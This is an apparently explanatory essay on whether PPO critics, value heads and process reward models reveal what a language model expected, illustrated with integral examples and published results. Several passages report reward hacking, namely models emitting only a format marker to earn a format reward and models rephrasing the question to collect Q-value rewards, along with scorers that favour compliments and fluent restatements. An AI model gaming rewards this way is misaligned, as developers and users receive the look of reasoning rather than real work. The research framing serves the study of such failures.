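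The main argument for belief maps over simulation was that an agent's expectations may differ from what really happens. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* lists four causes of this gap. Two of them, randomness in the environment and differences between the training and real environments, cannot arise when the environment only adds tokens to a text. The other two, biased learning methods and the reuse of stored experiences, could distort a learned belief map but would not affect a sample of the model's own writing.

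The gap returns when something responds to the text. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that in a multi-turn conversation the next state is no longer certain, because it includes the user's or tool's reply. Suppose developers train a research assistant with a search tool that always finds the right article on the first try, but the tool that customers use fails half the time. A simulation with the customers' tool would show the assistant running one failed search after another, but not that it keeps trying because searching always worked in training. The developers could discover this by running the simulation with the training version of the tool, if they kept it.

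Restarting is also harder once the model can act on the world. Feeding a transcript back into the model restores the text, but it doesn't restore files the model has deleted or recall emails it has sent.

A grader can cause the same problem even when the model writes alone. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies training in which the automatic checks are noisy. If a checker accepted answers in the wrong units, for example, the model would learn that these answers earn a reward. If we then scored new continuations with a better checker, we would see the model repeatedly choosing a step that leads to failure, and we would need the original checker to understand why.

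### Splitting up a single reward

Towers and colleagues explain an action by predicting the reward at each future step. When the only reward is a 1 for a correct final answer, the prediction for any given step is the probability that the response will end there and be correct. For a sentence that leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, the schedule might look like this:

| Tokens until the end | 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | More than 300 | Total |
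|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Towers and colleagues group steps this way for long tasks because the number of outputs would otherwise grow with every step predicted. Here the schedule shows roughly how long a correct solution would take, but not what the solution would be or what happens in the other 30% of cases.

Timing also becomes less useful for explaining a preference. The drone preferred the coins only because of discounting, which most language-model training doesn't use. Timing matters again if the reward depends on length. Yang and colleagues' ThinkPrune method gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit during training. A model trained this way might prefer a quick but error-prone method over a reliable one that often exceeds the limit, and comparing when each method tends to finish would explain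 that preference.

Ruggeri and colleagues' approach predicts the probability of chosen events at each step. It should transfer better because the events don't have to produce a reward. One event might be "the response states a final answer".

Splitting the reward by source does not help when the only reward is a correctness check, but many training recipes also reward format, length or style. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of its training runs produced models that earned the format reward without reasoning, by writing trivial responses such as only the marker that opens the reasoning section. Separate estimates for each reward source could have exposed this problem.

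Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the right format earns 0.2. A value of 0.2 could describe a model that always gets the format right and never solves the problem, or one that solves it 20% of the time and always gets the format wrong. Separate estimates for correctness and format would be 0 and 0.2 for the first model, and 0.2 and 0 for the second.

### Does the value guide the choice?

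A Q-learning agent chooses actions by their Q-values, whereas a language model samples each token from the probabilities it outputs. A critic can affect the language model's choice only through training, and its influence there may be weaker than it seems.

Han and Hu explain a standard result about baselines, which are numbers that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward. A baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the response. To see why, take the choice between substitution and integration by parts again, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and Q-values of 0.90 and 0.10. In the simplest kind of training, sampling substitution changes the model's preference for it by 0.25 times the reward minus the baseline b. Sampling integration by parts changes that preference by −0.75 times the reward minus b. The average change is:

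0.75 × 0.25 × (0.90 − b) − 0.25 × 0.75 × (0.10 − b) = 0.1875 × 0.80 = 0.15

The baseline b cancels out, so a critic that always predicted 50 would, on average, push the model in the same direction as an accurate critic, which would set b to 0.70. Developers want an accurate critic because it makes the individual updates far less noisy.

In practice, PPO usually blends the critic's predictions over several steps, so the critic's errors can bias the updates. Han and Hu show that clipping can also make the choice of baseline matter. Still, the critic's score for substitution is at most part of how the model came to favour it.

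Some systems do use the critic while writing. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes a method that keeps the critic after PPO training and uses it to search through possible continuations before choosing each token. The resulting text scored much better on preference than text sampled from the trained model alone. An explanation based on the critic is more plausible as an account of why such a system chose its words, because a different score from the critic could have led to a different choice. Rafailov and colleagues interpret an ordinary language model's token scores as Q-values, which would mean the model itself contains the estimate of future reward.

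### Two sentences with the same value

Suppose the student now wants the integral of 2x·cos(x²) from 0 to 2, which is sin 4. The model could continue in two ways.

The first is "Let u = x²." In 70% of continuations, the model reaches sin 4. In the other 30%, it leaves the upper limit at 2 instead of changing it to 4 and answers sin 2.

The second is "Expand cos(x²) as a power series." In 70% of continuations, the model integrates each term, recognises the result as the series for sin(x²) and answers sin 4. In the other 30%, it loses track of the algebra and reaches the token limit before giving an answer.

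| Next sentence | Ends with sin 4 | Ends with sin 2 | No answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let u = x²." | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "Expand cos(x²) as a power series." | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The values are equal because the checker gives zero both for a wrong answer and for no answer. The difference would matter to the student, who could easily copy down sin 2 without noticing the mistake but would find a missing answer hard to overlook. Even a perfectly accurate critic would score both sentences at 0.70, so a contrastive explanation based on those scores would show no difference between them.

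Adding a format reward would remove only some of the ambiguity in this case. If every finished answer earned an extra 0.1, the values would become 0.80 and 0.77. But the first sentence would still have the same value as one that led to −sin 4 in 30% of continuations.

The theorem in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* applies to tasks with more than one optimal policy. Text generation easily meets this condition. A correctness checker gives "the answer is sin 4" and "we get sin 4" the same reward, so one optimal policy could always write the first and another could always write the second. A drift penalty would leave only one optimal policy, but it wouldn't make values easier to interpret. The two sentences have the same value under an ordinary, imperfect model, and a single number can't represent the probabilities of three different endings.

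The theorem therefore means we can't work out the expected outcome from a single score, but we can still sample. Its argument starts from the agent's values, but with a language model we also have the policy and can run it from any prefix. If we sampled 20 continuations after each sentence, we would expect about six to end with sin 2 after "Let u = x²" and none after the power series. The probability that all 20 continuations of the first sentence miss sin 2 is 0.7^20, or less than 1 in 1,000.

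## Can a value head tell us what the model expected?

Sampling 20 continuations after every sentence is slow, but a model trained with PPO already has a critic, whose value head predicts success from any prefix in a single pass. These predictions might show how likely success looked at each point in a solution. However, even a perfect value head couldn't distinguish an expected answer of sin 2 from an expected failure to answer.

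### How the value head learns

Developers can build the critic from a copy of the language model or, if they have one, the reward model. Kazemnejad and colleagues explain that this lets the critic start with what the copied model has already learned.

The value head starts untrained, and *S3AC* (2026) reports that it dominated the critic's early updates. The paper's recipe therefore loosens the usual cap on update size, which would have shrunk the changes to the rest of the network.

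Once a response is finished, the training program compares the critic's prediction at every token with the reward. For a response of T tokens that earns a reward of R, the loss is usually the average squared error:

loss = (1/T) × Σ (V(sₜ) − R)²

With a pass-or-fail reward, no discount and no drift penalty, R is the same at every position. If a solution to the definite integral ends with the correct answer, sin 4, the target is 1 for all of its prefixes, and if it ends with sin 2, the target is 0 for all of them, including those before the mistake.

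A critic trained on outcomes of 1 or 0 can still learn to predict the probability of success. Suppose ten responses pass through the same prefix and seven succeed. A prediction of v would have a total squared error of 7(v − 1)² + 3v², which is lowest at v = 0.7, the fraction that succeeded. With enough visits to each prefix, the critic would learn the correct values. But long prefixes almost never recur, so the critic is typically trained on a single 1 or 0 for each one and has to generalise from similar text.

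### Reading the curve

An explanation based on the critic would plot its predictions along the model's working. For the integral of 2x·cos(x²) from 0 to 2, an accurate critic might produce these (invented) scores:

| Latest sentence | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| "Let u = x²." | 0.70 |
| "Then du = 2x dx." | 0.71 |
| "The integral becomes the integral of cos u from 0 to 2." | 0.06 |
| "So the answer is sin 2." | 0.00 |

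The large drop comes where the model doesn't change the upper limit from 2 to 4. Before the end of the response, the change in true value from one prefix to the next is exactly the advantage of the text in between, because writing the text only extends the prefix. We could also make a contrastive explanation by separately adding "Let u = x²" and "Integrate by parts" to the same prompt and comparing the two scores.

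Even a perfect critic only gives the chance that this particular model will succeed, so the value can drop when the model hasn't made a mistake. Integration by parts is a legitimate way to start the original problem, but in the first example it lowered the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.10 because the model rarely finished the solution correctly from there. A real mistake may also barely change the value if the model usually notices and corrects it.

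### How accurate are real critics?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a PPO critic for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition maths problems. At each step of a response, they sampled 256 continuations and used the share that ended correctly as the true value. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of this share. The critic's accuracy rose during training, but only to about 65%. It sometimes gave high scores to prefixes that nearly always led to failure and low scores to prefixes that nearly always led to success.

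The test slightly overstates the prediction error, because 256 continuations give only an estimate of the true value. For a prefix with a true value of 0.5, even a perfect prediction would differ from the sampled share by more than 0.05 about one time in nine. Sampling noise accounts for only part of the measured error.

A contrastive explanation depends more on whether the critic can rank the alternatives. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training. VinePPO's estimates, which by default average nine sampled continuations, identified the best step much more reliably, so the steps differed enough to be ranked.

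The critic was also less accurate at later steps of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the critic's training data, so it can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

*TPPO* tests whether the critic's predictions at least rise and fall with the true value. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and examined 512 responses at each of five stages of training. They estimated the true value at nine points in each response, using 128 continuations per point, and compared the changes between points with the changes in the critic's predictions. The critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last, which is slightly worse than chance.

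In one response, the model correctly worked out that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. This mistake lowered the true chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036, so its curve would have made the step look like a slight improvement.

Many of the changes in this test were so small that sampling noise determined their apparent direction, which no critic could predict. The researchers therefore also looked at just the changes larger than one standard error, a measure of the expected sampling noise. In a separate test with a fixed language model, a standard critic was right 50.51% of the time on all changes and 51.19% of the time on the larger ones. Noise alone would produce changes this large about a third of the time, so the test probably understates how well critics detect large changes, but it still gives little reason to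 trust the curve.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that critics' predictions tend to be too flat over the course of a response. The true chance of success often rose or fell sharply between two points while the critic's prediction hardly changed. They call this *value flattening* and identify two likely causes.

One is the loss itself, which directly penalises any variation in the predictions within a response. For each response, the loss equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. Suppose a successful response contains two prefixes with true values of 0.5 and 0.9. Predicting these values correctly gives an average squared error of (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13, while predicting 0.7 for both gives only 0.09.

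Over many responses, the correct predictions would still have the lowest loss, because responses that reach the second prefix succeed more often. But the critic may be trained on that exact text only once, so to make these predictions it has to learn which features make the second prefix better.

The other cause is that neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token. The critic represents them similarly, so an update that raises its prediction for one tends to raise its predictions for the others.

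Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a frozen grid without falling into holes. As they made the grid larger, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate.

### Why can a bad curve still help training?

The critic's baseline does not change the average update, so the critic mainly reduces noise in individual updates. It can remove much of that noise without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

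Suppose a model solves half of its training problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and a critic predicts 0.95 at every token of a response to an easy problem and 0.05 at every token of a response to a hard one. These predictions are flat within each response, so they give no information about individual steps. Yet subtracting them from the rewards cuts the variance by 81%, from 0.25 to 0.0475.

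Researchers call this percentage the *explained variance* and routinely use it to measure a critic's quality. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested critics with explained variances between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally suggest that they were well trained. The example shows how a critic can score this high and still be useless for explaining individual steps.

Real critics seem to move in this direction during training. Li and colleagues found that a standard PPO critic became better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions came to vary less within each response.

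If critics mainly reduce noise, they should help most when noise is high. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, which compared PPO and GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs. On tasks where a language model runs commands on a computer, PPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO when each update used 128 or 512 responses. With 2,048 responses per update, the difference was at most 0.6 points, because averaging over more responses had already removed much of the noise.

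### Can researchers build a better critic?

Li and colleagues reduced flattening by training the critic on only a few widely spaced prefixes per response, usually 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. This cut the error in the shape of the curve by 36%, 11% and 21% at those three points. Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score also rose, from 37.6% under ordinary PPO to 45.6%.

*TPPO* replaces the ordinary critic, which predicts the value of each prefix separately, with one that keeps a running total of the log-odds of success. Each token adds to or subtracts from this total, which the critic converts into a probability. With the same fixed language model and the same loss, this critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.71% of the time, against 50.70% for an ordinary one, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. During full PPO training, the ordinary critic deteriorated,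 and TPPO's critic led by 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four stages.

The effect on the language models was much larger. The two main models' average maths scores were 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with PPO. A new critic can therefore improve training considerably and still be a poor guide to individual steps.

*Bringing Value Models Back* argues that predicting success may require checking the working line by line, which is difficult for a value head because it has to produce its answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The supporting theory concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't prove that ordinary maths solutions are too hard to evaluate this way. But in the paper's experiments, increasing the critic from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters hardly reduced its error.

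The paper's *generative critic* writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the size and average success rate of the language model it is evaluating. During reinforcement learning, the critic's reward is 1 − (R − v)², where R is the actual outcome and v is the critic's score divided by 10.

The researchers tested both kinds of critic by asking them to pick the best of several possible next segments of a solution:

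| Number of options | Random guessing | Value head | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative critic was clearly better, but it was still wrong two-thirds of the time when there were eight options. Some of these apparent errors may come from the test, which used only 32 continuations to determine the best option.

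The scores themselves improved less on familiar problems. The mean squared error was 0.053 for the generative critic and 0.067 for the value head, or typical errors of about 0.23 and 0.26. Part of this is again sampling noise. The gap was wider on unfamiliar problems. The error was 0.025 against 0.052 on a set of harder competition problems, and 0.030 against 0.058 on science questions.

Given the same prompt, GPT-5 did surprisingly badly at the same task, with an error of 0.129 compared with 0.051 for the trained critic, which has only 8 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to GPT-5 lacking enough information about the model it is evaluating. Recognising a mistake is not enough to predict the outcome, because the model might later correct it.

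A generative critic can also give written reasoning along with its score. In one example, the model had to find where two curves have parallel tangents and wrongly dismissed a valid solution. The critic's score fell from 0.6 to 0.1, and its reasoning identified the misconception. Unlike a value head, such a critic could state the expected outcome for our integral, by writing that the model did not change the limits and will probably answer sin 2.

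However, training rewards the critic only for an accurate score and doesn't check its written reasoning, so the critic could learn to score accurately even when that reasoning is wrong. To trust its prediction of sin 2, we would have to sample continuations and see how often that answer appears.

Several other papers from 2026 try to make critics more reliable:

- *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic by classification, in place of the usual squared-error regression.
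- *EasyPPO* (2026) traces unstable critics to the handling of overlong responses and to rewards that are noisier for some responses than for others.
- *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports two methods that estimate values more accurately than PPO or GRPO, though one of them worked well on only one type of problem.
- *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) restricts predictions to the possible range of rewards, among other changes. It matched or beat methods like GRPO while using one response per prompt, and it concludes that critics are not an inherent weakness.

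None of these changes would remove value ambiguity. When the reward can only be 1 or 0, even a critic that predicted the full reward distribution would provide only the probability of getting a 1.

### Whose expectation is it?

Even if researchers built a perfectly accurate critic, its predictions would still be the critic's rather than the language model's. The model doesn't use the critic when it writes "Let u = x²", and it writes the same text after developers discard the critic.

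Yang and colleagues found that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce noise during training. In some other areas of reinforcement learning, developers train the policy directly to choose actions that the critic scores highly, but Yang and colleagues describe this approach as unexplored for language models.

A critic provides weaker evidence of what the model expected than a belief map does. The consistency result at least ties the map to the Q-values the agent uses to choose actions, but no similar result ties a critic's predictions to anything the language model uses to generate text.

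Like KAT-Coder's critic, other critics may have information that the model lacks. Wei and colleagues gave their maths critics the reference answer and a worked solution, and their computer-task critics the hidden tests that determined the reward. This extra information can make a critic better at predicting the language model's chance of success, but a worse guide to what the model expected. For example, a critic given the correct answer, sin 4, can lower its score as soon as the working starts to lead to sin 2, when the model itself may have no reason to expect failure.

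Models trained with GRPO never had a critic. A critic can be trained for a finished model, as *TPPO* and *Bringing Value Models Back* both do in experiments with a frozen language model, but it cannot have influenced what the model learned. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates value from the language model's own internal states instead of using a separate full-size critic. This would at least bring the estimate closer to the network that produces the words.

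The best reply to this objection is that a critic trained alongside the model is still evidence of what training rewarded. The critic learned from the same responses and rewards as the model, and its predictions helped determine how much each token's probability changed.

Suppose a critic's score rises whenever a response compliments the user. This suggests that compliments tended to earn a higher reward, so training may have made them more common. The old critic would still score compliments higher even if the developers later fixed the reward model.

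This evidence is more useful for broad habits than for individual steps, because critics are better at distinguishing whole responses. It is also incomplete, because the saved critic is normally the final version, and earlier versions influenced most of the training. Developers who still have the original reward model can score complete responses with it directly, which is probably more reliable.

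Even when the critic correctly shows that compliments earned more reward, that explains only how the model learned to give them. Training could have made compliments more likely without the model predicting, as it writes one, how the user or the reward model will respond.

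## Can a process reward model tell us what a step was for?

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished response. Developers use these step scores to choose between candidate solutions and as extra rewards during training. Several process reward models are free to download, so they could provide step-by-step scores for a language model that never had a critic or whose critic is no longer available. But a score of 0.9 can mean two different things, depending on how developers trained the process reward model.

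### Two kinds of model with one name

Some process reward models learn from steps that a person or another language model has labelled right or wrong. We can call these reward models *step judges*.

Others learn from how often solutions succeed after a step, so we can call them *success predictors*. To label a step, developers give a language model the problem and the solution up to the end of that step, sample several continuations and check the final answers. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn the results into a label. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

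soft label = (number of continuations that reach the correct answer) / (number of continuations sampled)

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none do. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a value model should predict eventual success. By that definition, a model that predicts success is a value model, even if it is called a process reward model. When trained on soft labels, it estimates the same quantity as a value head, but it learns from several continuations of each prefix, while a value head usually learns from one.

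This affects how we should combine the scores. Suppose three consecutive steps score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, and errors are independent, the probability that all three are correct is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. If each score is the probability of eventual success, the last one already reflects the earlier steps, so the estimate is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked best for success predictors, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better for step judges. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses the last score from a Skywork model and the lowest score from a Qwen model.

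We can't use a step judge to answer the student's question about why the model chose substitution. Substitution and integration by parts are both valid first steps for the integral of 2x·cos(x²), so a perfect step judge would give both full marks, even though substitution led to a correct answer 90% of the time and integration by parts 10%. A success predictor's scores could at least reflect that difference.

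### How can a wrong step score well?

Take the integral from 0 to 2 again, where the correct answer is sin 4. Suppose developers label two possible steps, using eight continuations from a strong model and eight from a weak one (the numbers are invented):

| Step | Is it correct? | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The integral becomes the integral of cos u from 0 to 2." | No | 6 of 8 succeed | 0 of 8 succeed |
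| "Expand cos(x²) as a power series." | Yes | 7 of 8 succeed | 0 of 8 succeed |

The strong model often corrects the upper limit to 4, so the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. The weak model can't finish the power series, so the correct step gets 0 for both labels. These labels accurately record what happened, and they mislead only if we read them as judgments of the step itself.

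Xie and colleagues give examples of both errors from a success predictor. In one solution, the language model correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, and the score fell from 90.8 to 40.3 out of 100. In another, it treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37, and the step scored 88.9. That high score was not necessarily a wrong prediction, because a continuation could still have caught the mistake. But the score was still 58.9 after the solution gave its incorrect final answer, when the chance of success was zero, so this process reward model was unreliable even as a predictor of success.

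These errors are common in the training labels too. Xie and colleagues generated hard labels with seven language models, and these labels matched human labels only 61% to 67% of the time.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied where such errors occur, using 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. Labels that flagged a mistake too early were usually on problems that the continuing model rarely solved. When a strong Qwen model's labels flagged a mistake too late, it was usually on problems that the model solved easily, because it could repair the error. A Llama model's late flags were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems.

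Both papers propose corrections. Xie and colleagues use a language model to find continuations that succeed only by fixing the step, and count these as failures. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%. For steps near an apparent error, Ding and colleagues divide the soft label by the continuing model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If a model solves the first integral 70% of the time, integration by parts would get 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, and substitution would get 1. The division makes labels from strong and weak models easier to compare.

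These corrections help developers who want a step judge, but they make the score harder to interpret as an expectation. If a model usually fixes a certain mistake after making it, its chance of success after the mistake is high, and a label that counts every repair as a failure would hide this.

### Whose expectation does the score reflect?

A success predictor estimates how often the model that wrote the continuations would succeed. Ding and colleagues make this point about what they call the "completer model". In the table above, the strong model's label of 0.75 is a poor estimate for the model from the previous section, which had only a 6% chance of success after making the same mistake.

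The score matches the explained model's own chance of success only if that model wrote the continuations, with the same sampling settings. Even then, further training may break the match, because it changes the model but not the labels. A step judge avoids this problem only because its annotators mark whether a step is correct, without estimating what any model will do next.

Sampling also adds noise. If a prefix has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. The same prefix could easily get a hard label of 0 in one labelling run and 1 in the next.

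*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) trains a process reward model to predict both a success rate and how reliable that prediction is. The model outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ, which describe a range of plausible success rates with a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). If μ is 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.10 when κ is 20 and about 0.26 when κ is 2. Using both outputs to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary process reward model.

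An explanation could also include this uncertainty, which would be more honest than giving only 0.70. But the uncertainty would still be about the success rate, not about which outcome to expect.

### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success rather than for its correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. They measure progress by the step's advantage, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. They calculate this advantage for a *prover* μ, a policy that usually differs from the model being trained.

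The subtraction matters because a Q-value mixes the quality of the step with how promising the solution already was. In one of their examples, a search program ranks partial solutions by Q-value. It keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, because the harmful step was added to a partial solution that was already much more likely to succeed. An explanation based on Q-values alone could likewise credit a step with progress that earlier steps had made.

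The prover is separate from the model because adding the model's own advantages to the reward would produce the same average update as rewarding only the final answer. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds regardless of the step, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad ones.

One way to build a stronger prover is to let a model make K attempts and keep the best. With a perfect checker, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Applied to the first integral, this gives:

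| Prover | After substitution | After integration by parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Best of 4 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The choice of method is decisive for a model with one attempt but hardly matters for a model with 32 attempts, so an explanation that substitution "helped a lot" is incomplete unless it specifies the prover.

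For training and search, the most useful prover was often a different model from the one being improved. When Setlur and colleagues used process rewards to guide a search, a 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, even though both soon became better at maths than the prover. Compared with rewarding only the outcome, the method raised accuracy by more than 6% and needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

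These are good reasons to train with a separate prover, but they make its scores less suitable for explanation. A 9-billion-parameter prover's scores measure how much a step would help that prover, which may struggle where the larger model being trained would not. The theory does require that roughly the same steps help both models. That is enough for training, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is right for the particular step a student asks about.

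### Are advantages safer than Q-values?

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding steps with Q-values from strong provers. The trained models learned to only rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so every one earned a high reward.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, provide a theoretical explanation. They prove that developers can use any policy's advantages as step rewards without changing which policy is best. The proof rests on an earlier result about the total advantage that a policy π collects on average:

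expected total advantage = expected reward of π − expected reward of μ

The last term is the same for every π, so ranking policies by total advantage gives the same order as ranking them by the original reward.

Suppose, for example, that a prover's chance of success starts at 0.70 and becomes 0.90, 0.80 and finally 1 after three successive steps. The advantages are +0.20, −0.10 and +0.20, which add up to 0.30, the final reward minus the starting value. Rephrasing the question at the start would leave the chance at 0.70, so its advantage would be 0. With Q-values as rewards, the same solution would earn 0.90 + 0.80 + 1 = 2.70, and each rephrasing at the start would add another 0.70.

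Q-values can mislead even when every solution has the same length. Jia and colleagues construct a task with two moves, in which the first leads to position B or position C. The best second move earns 1 from B and 2/3 from C. The policy μ plays badly, though, and its second move earns 0 from B and 1/2 from C. Its Q-values for the first move are therefore 0 for B and 1/2 for C. The table shows what an agent would earn by making the best second move:

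| First move | True reward | Total of Q-values | Total of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on the Q-values would go to C and lose a third of the available reward, while one trained on the advantages would correctly go to B.

This result is of limited use for explanation because it concerns totals over a whole solution. On the first move alone, the advantages still favour C, by 1/2 to 0. That is correct for μ, which would waste the opportunity at B, but wrong for an agent that plays well. The theorem holds for *any* policy μ, so it gives no reason to think that μ's prospects resemble those of the model we want to explain.

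A contrastive explanation can use either advantages or Q-values, because the value of the prefix cancels out when we compare two steps from the same prefix. Substitution beats integration by parts by 0.80 in both cases, since 0.90 − 0.10 (Q-values) and 0.20 − (−0.60) (advantages) are equal. The choice between them matters when we compare steps at different points, for example to find the step that helped most.

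### What do the scores respond to?

So far we have mostly assumed that the scores are accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of labels affects the scores by training otherwise similar process reward models on four datasets. They used two tests. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there isn't one, and the benchmark result balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. In the other test, the model picks the best of eight solutions and is graded on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

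| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score (out of 100) | Accuracy when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (the existing Math-Shepherd dataset) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations (the team's own) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, despite being the smallest dataset. The team's own sampled labels were best for picking a solution with the right answer, which is closer to what those labels measure, but the differences were small. Taking the most common answer among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than picking a solution with any of the sets of labels.

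On the hardest set of problems, the process reward model trained on the team's sampled labels classified 54% of flawless solutions as flawless, compared with 86% for the one trained on human labels. We would expect this if the sampled labels penalised correct steps when the continuing model couldn't finish the solution.

The opposite error appeared in solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. A process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the fault in only 3.8% of these cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. This is a serious failure for a model that judges steps, but a high score may have been reasonable for one that predicts success, since these solutions did reach the right answer.

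Zhang and colleagues addressed this by keeping only the solutions for which the sampled labels and an AI judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the data. The filtered data worked much better than the full set of sampled labels on ProcessBench, and the team used the same approach to train the process reward models it released. But the filter removes the cases where correctness and likely success differ, so a model trained this way has little chance to learn the difference, and it is harder to know which of the two its score represents.

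They also found that the scores from some process reward models depend little on the process. In four public models, more than 40% of the selected solutions had their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. When this happens, the scores of the intermediate steps have little influence on which solution is selected.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested whether scores change when they shouldn't. They took 4,687 solutions to maths problems, many with a deliberately inserted mistake, and edited them in three ways that preserved the final answer. They added redundant restatements, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, or inserted confident phrases such as "clearly". The table shows how closely each process reward model's scores tracked correctness before and after these changes, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would be none:

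| Process reward model | Original | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Reordering hurt Math-Shepherd and Skywork most, while restatements hurt the Qwen and DeepSeek models most. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores were only weakly related to correctness to begin with. Confident phrases barely affected the correlations, although they raised the Qwen model's score by more than 10% in about one solution in seven.

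Restatements raised the Qwen model's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Some of this increase may come from averaging, because the paper's analysis treats a solution's score as the average of its step scores. Suppose three steps have accurate success estimates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.70. Restating the last step twice, with a score of 0.9 each time, raises the average to 0.78, an increase of 11%, even though no individual score is wrong.

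Score changes after reordering are harder to justify, because the number of steps stays the same. Even so, a success predictor's scores can reasonably depend on which facts appear first. Reordering also made some solutions invalid (11.3% of a sample checked by three annotators), and the researchers removed such cases from the results. The test covers only mathematics, so the weaknesses might differ in code or conversation.

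Tiwari and colleagues similarly conclude that process reward models partly track fluent style instead of valid reasoning. An explanation based on these models' scores could therefore count a step as progress because it is written fluently.

### What can an explanation claim?

With good enough data, a success predictor can support the claim "this step raised the chance of success for policy X". We need to know which policy X is, estimate its chance of success before and after the step, and sample more continuations than developers typically use for labels. If the true chance rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and we sample eight continuations at each point, the standard error of the measured rise is about 0.19, almost as large as the rise itself. With 100 continuations at each point, it falls to about 0.05.

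Neither kind of process reward model can show the student that the purpose of the substitution was to reach the integral of cos u. Even a perfect model of either kind would score "Let u = x²" and "Expand cos(x²) as a power series" equally, because both steps are correct and both led to the right answer 70% of the time.

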